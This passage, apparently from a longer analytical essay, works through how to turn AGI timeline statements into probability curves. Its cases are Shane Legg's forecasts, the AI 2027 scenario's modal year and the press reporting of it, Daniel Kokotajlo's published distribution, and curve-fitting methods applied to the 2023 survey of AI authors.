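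The LessWrong answers give a much wider curve. The three dates are 6, 16 and 38 years from the start of 2012, and the outer two imply a spread of $\ln(38/6)/2.56 = 0.72$, almost double that of the blog post. The table compares the two, with any values Legg did not state filled in from a lognormal.

| | Blog post | LessWrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 10th percentile | April 2021 | 2018 (stated) |
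| Mode | 2025 (stated) | mid-2021 |
| Median | December 2026 | 2028 (stated) |
| Mean | 2028 (stated) | late 2032 |
| 90th percentile | January 2036 | 2050 (stated) |
| Chance of no arrival by 2050 | 0.6% | 10% |

Legg's forecasts conflict even without assuming a lognormal. In 2009 he put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, and in 2011 he put only 80% between 2018 and 2050. An interval that holds less of the probability should be shorter, but the 2011 interval is 14 years longer.

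The conditions attached to the two predictions do not explain the difference. The LessWrong question assumed no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic development, which ought to make late arrival less likely. Legg may have changed his mind. In a comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman had objected that such a confident forecast needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed the same research had similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a biased selection. But if he widened his distribution because of this objection, it is odd that he said at the end of 2011 that the old one had not changed.

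A more likely cause is that the interviewer asked for the early and late dates separately. Soll and Klayman's experiments suggest that this produces wider ranges. Neither set of figures is clearly correct, so a fair record of Legg's view in 2011 would give a spread of 0.37 to 0.72.

### Carrying the old curve forward

A forecast from 2011 assigns some probability to years that have now passed. If AGI hasn't arrived, that probability has to move to later dates. Legg thinks it hasn't, and *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he called it premature to declare AGI achieved. Anyone who accepts Huang's or Brockman's declaration that AGI has arrived would instead score the 2011 forecast against the arrival date.

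Removing the past years and rescaling what remains is called conditioning on non-arrival. If $s$ is the time that has passed without AGI, the new curve is

$$F(t \mid \text{not by } s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

Suppose AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, 15 years after the starting point. The blog curve had reached 50.5% by then, leaving 49.5% for later dates. The new median is the date by which half of that remainder has arrived, where the old curve reaches $50.5\% + 24.75\% = 75.25\%$. The standard normal value for 75.25% is 0.682, so the wait is

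$$14.93 \times e^{0.372 \times 0.682} \approx 19.2 \text{ years}$$

from the start of 2012. The median moves from December 2026 to spring 2031, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 drops from 64% to 27%.

On the LessWrong curve, the same step moves the median from 2028 to the end of 2036. The gap between the two medians grows from about a year to nearly six. The wider curve had more probability at late dates, so ruling out the early ones moves its median further. The width a converter picks for an old claim therefore affects what the claim implies today.

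The narrower the curve, the more a missed date should also lower the probability that AGI is coming at all. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 forum thread, starts from a 90% belief that AI is possible and a bell curve of dates centred on 2050. If no AI has appeared by 2070, the belief falls to 17% with a standard deviation of 10 years, but only to 52% with a standard deviation of about 17 years.

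Neither of Legg's distributions includes a probability of never. If a converter adds 10% to the blog curve, conditioning on no AGI by the end of 2026 raises it to

$$\frac{0.10}{1 - 0.90 \times 0.505} \approx 18\%$$

and the median moves to August 2032 instead of spring 2031.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) makes a similar adjustment, reweighting distributions to account for the failure to develop AGI so far. But conditioning uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived and leaves out everything else that has happened in AI since 2011. The result is what Legg's old belief would imply if he had learned nothing else, so it is a useful baseline for his later statements but a poor substitute for them.

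### The same year, again

Legg has kept giving 2028 or a date close to it. In the October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel read him the blog prediction and asked how he had been so accurate so early. Legg ended his answer with "I think there's a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". He joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, even though he had only said 50%.

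That answer almost exactly matches the blog curve, which gives a 51% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, conditional on no AGI by October 2023. Legg had turned a mean into a median, but after almost 12 years without AGI, the curve's median had moved to late 2028 anyway. So even if he was only repeating his old belief, his statement was consistent with it.

Two years later, Legg repeated the date in an interview with Hannah Fry, released on 11 December 2025 as Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, or in roughly two years, with "full AGI" three to six years after that. By then his date no longer matched the blog curve, which implied a median of mid-2030 and only a 37% chance by the end of 2028. Either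 Legg had become more optimistic than the old curve, he had not recalculated, or he was now predicting something easier.

Legg seems to have renamed the event he was forecasting between 2023 and 2025 without changing it, although the new name suggests an easier one. In 2023 he told Patel that by AGI he meant a machine able to do the cognitive things "that people can typically do, possibly more". That is close to minimal AGI, which, in The Decoder's account, can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

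The comparison with 2011 is less certain because Legg wrote then only of "roughly human level" AGI. If he meant something like full AGI, his 2025 statement puts it at about 2031 to 2034. The two curves from 2011, carried forward to December 2025, have medians in the middle of 2030 and at the end of 2035. On that reading, his forecast for the original event has hardly changed, and 2028 is now his date for an easier milestone.

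There is some evidence that Legg is simply repeating his estimate. In *DeepMind: The Podcast*, a transcript of excerpts from an earlier series, he said he had "always felt" that the chance of AGI was about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish". He remembers the date loosely, so he may not be adjusting it each year.

However, Legg has also given a reason for holding the date steady. He told Patel that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, and models in the 2020s to train on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2023 he thought this first step had happened and saw no big obstacles ahead. A forecaster whose intermediate predictions come true can reasonably become more confident, which can cancel out the delay added by conditioning on AGI not having arrived yet.

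Legg's December 2025 statement is best recorded as a new forecast of minimal AGI, with a note that he has given the same year since 2011. It counts as new because he gave a new probability and defined the event, and no formula applied to the old curve would produce the same answer. It should replace his earlier entries in a pool of forecasts, because three entries from one person would make it look as if several forecasters agreed on 2028.

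### Choosing a width for the new date

The new forecast gives one date and one probability, so the converter again has only a single point to work from. If "by 2028" means the start of that year, which fits "roughly two years", the median wait from 11 December 2025 is 2.06 years.

The 0.37 in Legg's blog post is his own figure, but reusing it for a shorter wait narrows the range of dates, because a lognormal's spread measures uncertainty in proportion to the wait. A spread of 0.37 gives a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of almost 15 years when the median wait is 15 years, but only about two years when the median wait is two years. Nothing Legg said in the interview suggests that his uncertainty had shrunk so much.

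Conditioning the blog curve on no AGI by December 2025 gives a different result, with a 10th percentile of September 2026 and a 90th percentile of November 2038, which are 0.8 and 12.9 years away. A new lognormal starting in December 2025 would need a spread of about 1.1 to have the same ratio between those percentiles. Kokotajlo's stated 10% date and median imply nearly the same spread, 1.08, although he was forecasting a more capable kind of AI.

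| Spread | Where it comes from | 10th to 90th percentile | By end of 2026 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | blog post, reused unchanged | March 2027 – April 2029 | 4% | 99% |
| 0.72 | LessWrong answers, reused unchanged | October 2026 – February 2031 | 18% | 89% |
| 1.1 | blog curve, carried forward to December 2025 | June 2026 – May 2034 | 27% | 79% |

All three rows have the same median, and Legg's statement doesn't support any one of them over the others. The widest is the most defensible because it allows for the time that has already passed and agrees with another forecaster's figures. It also fits Legg's remarks to Patel that research often hits unexpected problems and that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI arrived after 2028. With a spread of 0.37, even a three-year delay beyond 2028 would have only a 1% chance.

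Any claim that names one date has the same problem, because the date doesn't determine the spread. The converter should look for a spread first in the speaker's other statements about the same event, then in the distributions of people with a similar median wait. If neither exists, the converter has to pick a conventional value, such as 1, and show the result for at least one narrower and one wider curve. The entry for Legg's 2025 claim should have "50% by 2028" in the column for what he said, and "spread 1.1, from the 2011 blog curve conditioned on non-arrival" in the column for what the converter added.

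## AI 2027: a most likely year read as a median

The year in the title of the scenario *AI 2027* was at or near the mode of its authors' forecasts for AGI, and their medians were later. Many readers took 2027 for the date by which the authors thought AGI would probably exist. One author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since published his whole probability distribution, so we can rebuild a curve from one number and compare it with the real one, which we can't do for Legg's 2028.

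### Where the title year came from

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In it, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started drafting the scenario in early 2024, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031, but he said in AXRP's *50*, a podcast episode about the scenario, that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one.

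A mode and a median together fix a lognormal curve. Rearranging the formula for the mode gives the spread, and putting the mode into the cumulative curve gives the probability of arrival by then:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\ln\frac{\text{median}}{\text{mode}}} \qquad F(\text{mode}) = \Phi(-\sigma)$$

Measured from publication to the middle of each year, Kokotajlo's mode was 2.2 years away and his median 3.2, which gives a spread of 0.61 and a 39% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If Lifland's mode was also 2027, his spread was 1.01 and his chance of AGI by the same date was 21%. Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a 20% chance that things go at least that fast, which is close to Lifland's figure.

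A story written month by month can also differ from what its authors expect overall. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the next month will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026, AI Futures Project listed errors in press coverage of its new forecasting model. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

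The new date the newspapers reported was the one the model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of the model's simulated dates. Suppose AGI requires three steps in sequence, each with a median of one year and a spread of 0.8. Adding the medians gives three years, but the median of the total is about 3.6 years, because a step can overrun by more than it can finish early. Adding the three modes gives only 1.6 years. The model's website also displayed Lifland's inputs by default, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

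The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Confusion continued after the correction. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) wrote in October that Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's median had already changed from 2027 eleven months before that supposed revision, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. The 2034 figure is closer to Lifland's median, which was January 2035.

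| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| His median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| His old mode with his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Voss's article | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but they got the size of the shift wrong. Readers needed the correct size to judge how far the evidence of 2025 had changed his view.

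### The medians since January 2026

By the time Voss's article appeared, the forecasts had been moving earlier for months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

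The large change came on 10 November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's entire human research staff, will likely arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. The January medians were for this second milestone.

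That range can be turned back into medians. The end of 2027 was 1.14 years away, so with a spread of 1, a 65% chance implies a median of August 2027 and a 35% chance implies July 2028. Both are far earlier than December 2030 and January 2035, but some of the shift may come from a change in what the authors were forecasting. Until August they had not settled whether to forecast what would happen or what would happen if nobody held development back. They have since chosen the second, which makes early dates more likely.

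The November post also shows how easily a probability becomes a date. In its title, the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", but in the text it is only "likely" and subject to a condition. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quotes the 35–65% correctly, then reduces it to a prediction of superintelligence in 2027 and argues that this is unlikely. Someone who put the probability at 35% could agree with that title. Tadepalli's substantive objection is that METR measured the automation of AI research and therefore provided no evidence on how quickly such automation leads to AI that beats experts in every other field. A dataset that recorded the two positions as "2027" and "not 2027" would omit this objection and exaggerate the rest of the disagreement.

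Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". His number may differ from AI 2027's by ten or twenty points, but reporting only the more likely outcome for each would make them opposite predictions. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

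### Rebuilding a known curve from its median

Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution offers a rare check on the methods used for Amodei, Hassabis and Legg. The test is how much of the curve someone could recover from only his median of December 2030, which was 4.9 years away in late January.

Besides the mode, the median and the outer percentiles, Forethought published a breakdown of the same curve by US presidential term. Ord gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. These add up to cumulative probabilities of 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. The table compares Kokotajlo's curve with five reconstructions that share its median. The final row, explained below, uses more than the median.

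| Curve | Peak | 10th percentile | By January 2029 | By January 2033 | By January 2037 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo's own** | 2028 | 2027 | 28% | 63% | 76% | after 2050 |
| Constant hazard | at once | 2026 | 35% | 63% | 79% | 2042 |
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 2029 | 2028 | 16% | 76% | 95% | 2035 |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 2027 | 2027 | 31% | 64% | 79% | 2043 |
| Lognormal, spread 1.25 | 2027 | 2027 | 35% | 61% | 74% | 2050 |
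| Lognormal, spread 1.5 | 2026 | 2026 | 37% | 59% | 71% | 2059 |
| Lognormal, spread 0.85, with 9% never | 2028 | 2027 | 30% | 64% | 78% | 2057 |

The constant-hazard model's main attraction is that it doesn't require choosing a width. It matches the 2033 figure exactly and misses the 2037 figure by three points. But its most likely arrival time is the present, whereas Kokotajlo thought the most likely time was two to three years away. Its 90th percentile is also at least eight years too early.

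The lognormal with a spread of 0.5 fits Kokotajlo's probabilities worst of the set. It gives 5% to dates after January 2037, where he gave 24%, and it gives the current presidential term barely half the probability he did. The conventional spread of 1 fits well up to 2037 and then fails in the same way as the constant hazard.

Widening the curve improves the fit in the tail but worsens it at the peak. The spread must be at least 1.24 to put the 90th percentile after 2050 but below 1 to put the peak in 2028, so no lognormal with this median can do both. The spread needed to match each date rises from 0.85 for January 2029 to 1.08 for January 2033, 1.15 for January 2037 and at least 1.24 for the 90th percentile. This means Kokotajlo's right tail is heavier than that of any lognormal that fits his probabilities for the early years.

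One fix is to reserve some probability for "never" or for dates so late that they amount to it. With 9% set aside and a spread of 0.85 for the rest, the curve stays within two percentage points of Kokotajlo's at all three dates and puts the peak and both outer percentiles in the right places. I would not read much into the 9% itself, because a very long tail would fit equally well.

Other forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In 2021 Lifland roughly agreed with a forecast he quotes from a writer he calls Holden, which gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, about 50% within 40 and about two thirds within 80. Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The next table gives the lognormal spread for each side of the median.

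| Forecast | Spread before the median | Spread after the median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | 0.85 | at least 1.24 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 1.08 | 1.65 |
| The view Lifland quotes, 2021 | at least 0.77 | 1.6 |

Three forecasts from people who know one another's work are a small sample, but all three are skewed in the same direction. A converter who has only a median could therefore use a split curve, with a spread of about 1 before the median and about 1.5 after it. For Kokotajlo, that gives 31% by January 2029, 59% by January 2033 and a 90th percentile of 2059. This curve is four points less accurate in 2033 but avoids the false confidence about late dates.

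### Guesses in the authors' own record

AI Futures Project also had to convert loose statements into medians when it charted its members' forecasts back to 2018. For some entries it only had to treat a bare year as the middle of that year, but for others it had to supply a median that nobody had stated.

In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040. The chart converts this to a median of 2070. In early 2020 he raised the probability to 40%, which the chart converts to a median of 2050. The chart qualifies both conversions with "maybe".

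A constant hazard gives a different answer. Counting 22 years from 2018 to 2040, the yearly rate and the median are

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-0.30)}{22} = 0.0162 \qquad \text{median} = \frac{\ln 2}{0.0162} \approx 42.8 \text{ years}$$

or about 2061, nine years before the date on the chart. The 2020 figure gives 2047, three years before. With a lognormal, the result depends on the spread:

| Curve | Median from 30% by 2040 (2018) | Median from 40% by 2040 (2020) |
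|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 2047 | 2043 |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 2055 | 2046 |
| Lognormal, spread 1.5 | 2066 | 2049 |
| Constant hazard | 2061 | 2047 |
| The authors' guess | 2070 | 2050 |

The guesses are later than every calculated value, but they imply similar spreads. Reaching 2070 from the first statement takes a spread of 1.64, and reaching 2050 from the second takes 1.60. Whoever filled the gaps seems to have had the same very wide curve in mind both times. The split curves above suggest that this width is reasonable for late dates.

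The choice matters much more for the 2018 entry, whose median moves by about 20 years between spreads of 0.5 and 1.5. The 2020 median moves by about six, because the 2020 probability, 40%, is closer to the 50% that defines a median. The choice also affects how far the median falls between the two entries. Kokotajlo's stated probability rose by ten points in those two years, and his median falls by 20 years on the chart, 14 on the constant-hazard model, and only four on a lognormal with a spread of 0.5.

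Some entries also use forecasts of events other than AGI. The 2030 median for November 2020 comes from a remark that the "point of no return" had about a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and the median for November 2023 is for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. AI Futures Project quotes the original words beside most entries, so readers can redo the conversion if they prefer another method. Ranges would still represent the 2018 and early 2020 forecasts better than points.

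### Whether one number can stand for the curve

Ord argues that no single number sums up a curve like Kokotajlo's. The peak is its only distinctive feature, and Kokotajlo thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by then. Ord concedes that the median is often a better number to give, but it falls at an unremarkable point on the graph. He imagines a policymaker who finally understands the distribution and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. The policymaker says it could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "4 years".

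He worries that when a named year passes without incident, people will dismiss whoever named it, and he expects some of this in 2027. He also thinks a single number is bad for planning. Someone who prepares only for the next presidential term, because it is the most likely of the four periods, gives up any hedge against an earlier arrival and any benefit from a later one.

Another weakness of the mode is that it depends on the length of the periods being compared. Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, falls in the current presidential term, but his most likely term is the next one. His median stays at December 2030 regardless of the period length.

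In the discussion of Ord's essay, readers asked why the scenario hadn't used 2029 or 2030, which lie between its authors' medians, and one called the choice of the most likely year a bit disingenuous. One of the scenario's authors replied that using a mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. On the fitted curves, 2027 falls within that range for both Kokotajlo and Lifland, but only just for Lifland, whose curve gives a 16% chance of arrival by the middle of that year. It is less clear whether the writers were open enough about the choice. Alexander's launch post explained it on the day of publication, but the note on the scenario's own page identifying 2027 as the modal year dates from November 2025, more than seven months later.

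A scenario needs a date, and setting it in a likely year can warn people about an early arrival of AGI without claiming that it is probable. But comparing forecasts requires a common statistic. Without one, nobody could have shown that the seven-year delay newspapers reported was really two and a half years. AI Futures Project used medians for its history because it had the most past data on them.

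Ord's objection is strongest against a median given alone, and adding the 10th and 90th percentiles answers most of it. With Kokotajlo's 10th percentile set at mid-2027 and his 90th at the start of 2051, a split curve through those dates and his median gives 30% by January 2029, 61% by January 2033 and 74% by January 2037, each within about two points of the true figure. The median and both percentiles still fit in a sentence short enough for an interview: "Even odds by the end of 2030, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of waiting past 2050."

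## The survey of AI authors: curves fitted to three answers

A survey can avoid much of the guesswork in converting public statements because it can ask for dates and probabilities together. The largest survey of AI researchers did this in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. Each respondent gave three points on their own arrival curve. The published dates still depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question and combined the curves.

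The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Grace, first ran in 2016 and again in 2022. For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025, Grace mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon".

### Two ways to ask for three points

The survey used two definitions of general human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

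Half the respondents answered in a fixed-probabilities form, giving the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half answered in a fixed-years form, giving the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For all tasks the last horizon was 40 years, a slip in an early round that the team kept for consistency.) The median answers were:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
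| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and the researchers recorded those answers as 100 million years. As a result, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of machines doing all tasks is 457,000. Four such answers among the 875 people who answered in that form would be enough to produce that mean.

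### From three answers to a published date

Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$ in years, and its cumulative probability is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total 100%. With a shape of 1, this is the constant-hazard model. A larger shape moves the peak into the future, and a shape below 1 makes arrival most likely immediately.

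If a respondent gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the computer looks for the shape and scale that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_j - F(t_j)\right)^2$$

The researchers then averaged everyone's fitted probabilities at each date (a linear pool with equal weights). The averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 for all tasks, and 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116 for all occupations.

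A gamma curve always rises to 100%, so the fit cannot represent a probability that the event never happens. If someone puts even odds at 50 years and says the chance will never reach 90%, the best fit runs through the earlier answers and then rises to 100%. Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the exact number they entered for "never", as one would expect if the curve reaches 100% long before then.

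### When the curve misses an answer

A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst fits, the curve passed through two answers and missed the other completely, and the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which in odds is 777 times what the respondent said.

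Squared error allows this because overshooting a 90% answer produces a squared error of at most 0.01. The fitted probability cannot exceed 100%, so the error cannot exceed 0.1, however steep the curve. Missing the 50% answer by 15 points produces a squared error of 0.0225, more than twice that maximum.

Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left[p_j\ln F(t_j) + (1-p_j)\ln\left(1-F(t_j)\right)\right]$$

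The log-loss penalty has no ceiling, because $\ln(1-F)$ falls without limit as $F$ approaches 100%. If the answer is 90% and the fitted value rises from 95% to 99.98%, the squared error grows about fourfold, while the log loss in excess of a perfect fit's grows about 25-fold.

Least squares and log loss produce different curves for a hypothetical respondent who gives all tasks a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. Each answer lies within the middle 70% of real responses, so none is unusual. The least-squares curve has a shape of about 4.5, which matches the 10% and 50% answers but gives a 99.9996% chance by year 100. The log-loss curve has a shape of about 1.1 and gives 19%, 37% and 92%. It misses all three answers, two of them by about ten points, but none of its values is absurd.

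A better loss function therefore reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The respondent said 50%, but the log-loss curve gives 37%. If the aim is to record what people believe, the curve should pass through their answers.

### Curves that match all three answers

Adamczewski's own solution was to use "flexible" curves, which interpolate smoothly between any number of stated points. The algorithm is proprietary, but the curves fitted to the survey are public. People who elicit probabilities from experts can use several open alternatives, each with its own assumption about the years after the last answer.

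The metalog, which Tom Keelin introduced in 2016, starts from the percentiles. It gives the date for each cumulative probability $p$ directly, and in the version for quantities that cannot be negative, three terms are enough for three answers:

$$\ln t = a_1 + a_2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + a_3\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the answers are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the coefficients need no computer search. For the invented respondent they are

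$$a_1 = \ln 20 = 3.00 \qquad a_2 = \frac{\ln(100/10)}{2\ln 9} = 0.524 \qquad a_3 = \frac{\ln\left(100\times 10/20^2\right)}{0.8\ln 9} = 0.521$$

The curve passes through all three answers. Its tail follows a power law, so far enough out, each doubling of the wait cuts the remaining probability by about 59%. Very lopsided answers can produce a metalog that assigns earlier dates to higher cumulative probabilities over part of its range, and the fitter then has to add terms or choose another curve.

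The maximum-entropy method selects the distribution that adds the least information to the answers. It spreads probability evenly between neighbouring points, which for this respondent means 1% a year for the first decade, 4% a year for the second, and 0.5% a year from then until year 100. For the last 10%, the method has no solution without a further constraint, because a flatter tail is always available. The converter has to supply one, since the respondent's answers don't, by choosing either an end date or an average wait beyond year 100. Choosing an average wait makes the tail exponential.

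The next table adds a split lognormal of the kind that suited Kokotajlo's forecast.

| Curve | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | – | 90% | – |
| Gamma, least squares | 10% | 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Gamma, log loss | 19% | 37% | 71% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Split lognormal | 10% | 50% | 77% | 90% | 97% |
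| Metalog | 10% | 50% | 79% | 90% | 95% |
| Maximum entropy, ending at 1,000 years | 10% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 91% |

The three exact curves differ by up to 14 percentage points at year 50, which falls between two dates the respondent answered for. Beyond the last of the respondent's dates, no answers constrain the curves. The metalog gives a 0.7% chance of a wait longer than 1,000 years, about seven times the split lognormal's figure. The choice of curve seldom matters much for a median or a date within this century, but it mostly determines anything that depends on the far tail, such as a mean.

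SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, deals with the problem by having a facilitator show experts the fitted curve and what it implies, so that they can object and revise. Our invented respondent would see "99% by year 50" and presumably object. SHELF's software also uses least squares on the cumulative probabilities, but it fits several families, including the normal, gamma, lognormal and Student-t. Their tails differ greatly. The gamma's is close to exponential, while the log-Student-t's is so heavy that the distribution's mean is infinite. Respondents to the AI survey entered their numbers without being shown a fitted curve.

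### Why averaging matters more than fitting

Adamczewski found that changing the fitting method hardly moved the published dates, despite the many poor fits. Log loss, flexible curves and other families such as the Weibull all produced nearly the same aggregate as the original method. Most individual fits were acceptable, and averaging over hundreds of people reduced the effect of the poor ones.

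A gamma curve also fits the median answers for all tasks very well. With a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years, the curve reaches 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53, compared with median answers of 5 and 50. The close fit is luck, since nobody had given a reason for choosing the gamma.

Replacing the mean of the respondents' probabilities with the median did change the result. In the fixed-years form, the mean chance of automating all occupations within 20 years was 12.3%, while the median was 2%, because a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, and the mean falls in between, where few respondents are. For dates centuries later, most respondents are nearly certain, and the doubters pull the mean below the median.

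| Analysis | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's recalculation of the published method, which gives a median for occupations of 2110, six years earlier than the paper's 2116. The last row changes several things at once, so pooling by the median explains most of the narrowing but not the whole difference. The pooled curve reaches 80% before either of the curves above it because the median isn't affected by how extreme the doubters are.

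Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. He picked it because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities at each date or of the dates at each probability. The mean of the dates is useless here because a few enormous answers dominate it. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which is more sensitive to extreme views. For example, if two people say 0.1% and 10%, their average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 1%. This method doesn't work for this survey because a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result.

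Of the two usable averages, the median describes the respondent in the middle, while the mean is the chance of the event if a randomly picked respondent's view is right. A forecast that should allow for the minority being right needs the mean. The median suits claims about what "the typical expert expects", ideally with the range. For automation by 2048, the middle half of Adamczewski's curves gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

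### Curves for forecasts that other people published

In January 2023, Epoch AI applied the same gamma method to published forecasts. Its literature review of timelines for AGI and transformative AI (roughly, AI with an economic impact like that of the industrial revolution) listed each forecast's probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with three percentiles. Where a source didn't state a figure, the reviewers read it off a fitted gamma curve and printed it in italics. They warned that the interpolation was partly subjective and would miss some of what the forecasters believed.

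Curve fitting can go wrong, as it did with the Holden Karnofsky forecast that Lifland quoted in 2021. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the figures for 2060 (about 50%) and 2100 (about two thirds) but left out the one for 2036 (more than 10%). The curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030.

Going from 50% to only 67% over 40 years requires a very flat curve, and a gamma can be that flat only with a shape of about 0.5. With a shape below 1, the most likely moment of arrival is the present, so the curve rises steeply at the start and reaches roughly 30% by 2036. Karnofsky's doubt about the late 21st century therefore leads to a high probability for the 2020s. His "more than 10%" by 2036 doesn't rule out 30%, but people who think the chance is 30% rarely say "more than 10%". If he meant 10%, a split lognormal through all three points gives a chance of only 2% to 3% by 2030, about a tenth of the figure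 in the table.

Epoch AI then combined the forecasts, weighting each by how much its staff trusted it. It used a linear average for forecasts from explicit models, which rest on competing assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for forecasts based on people's overall judgement. The medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. The reviewers caution that the combined dates depend even more on the aggregation method than on the weights, especially for the models. Anyone reusing the table would do better to leave out the italic figures and start from the forecasters' own numbers.

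### The same event, decades apart

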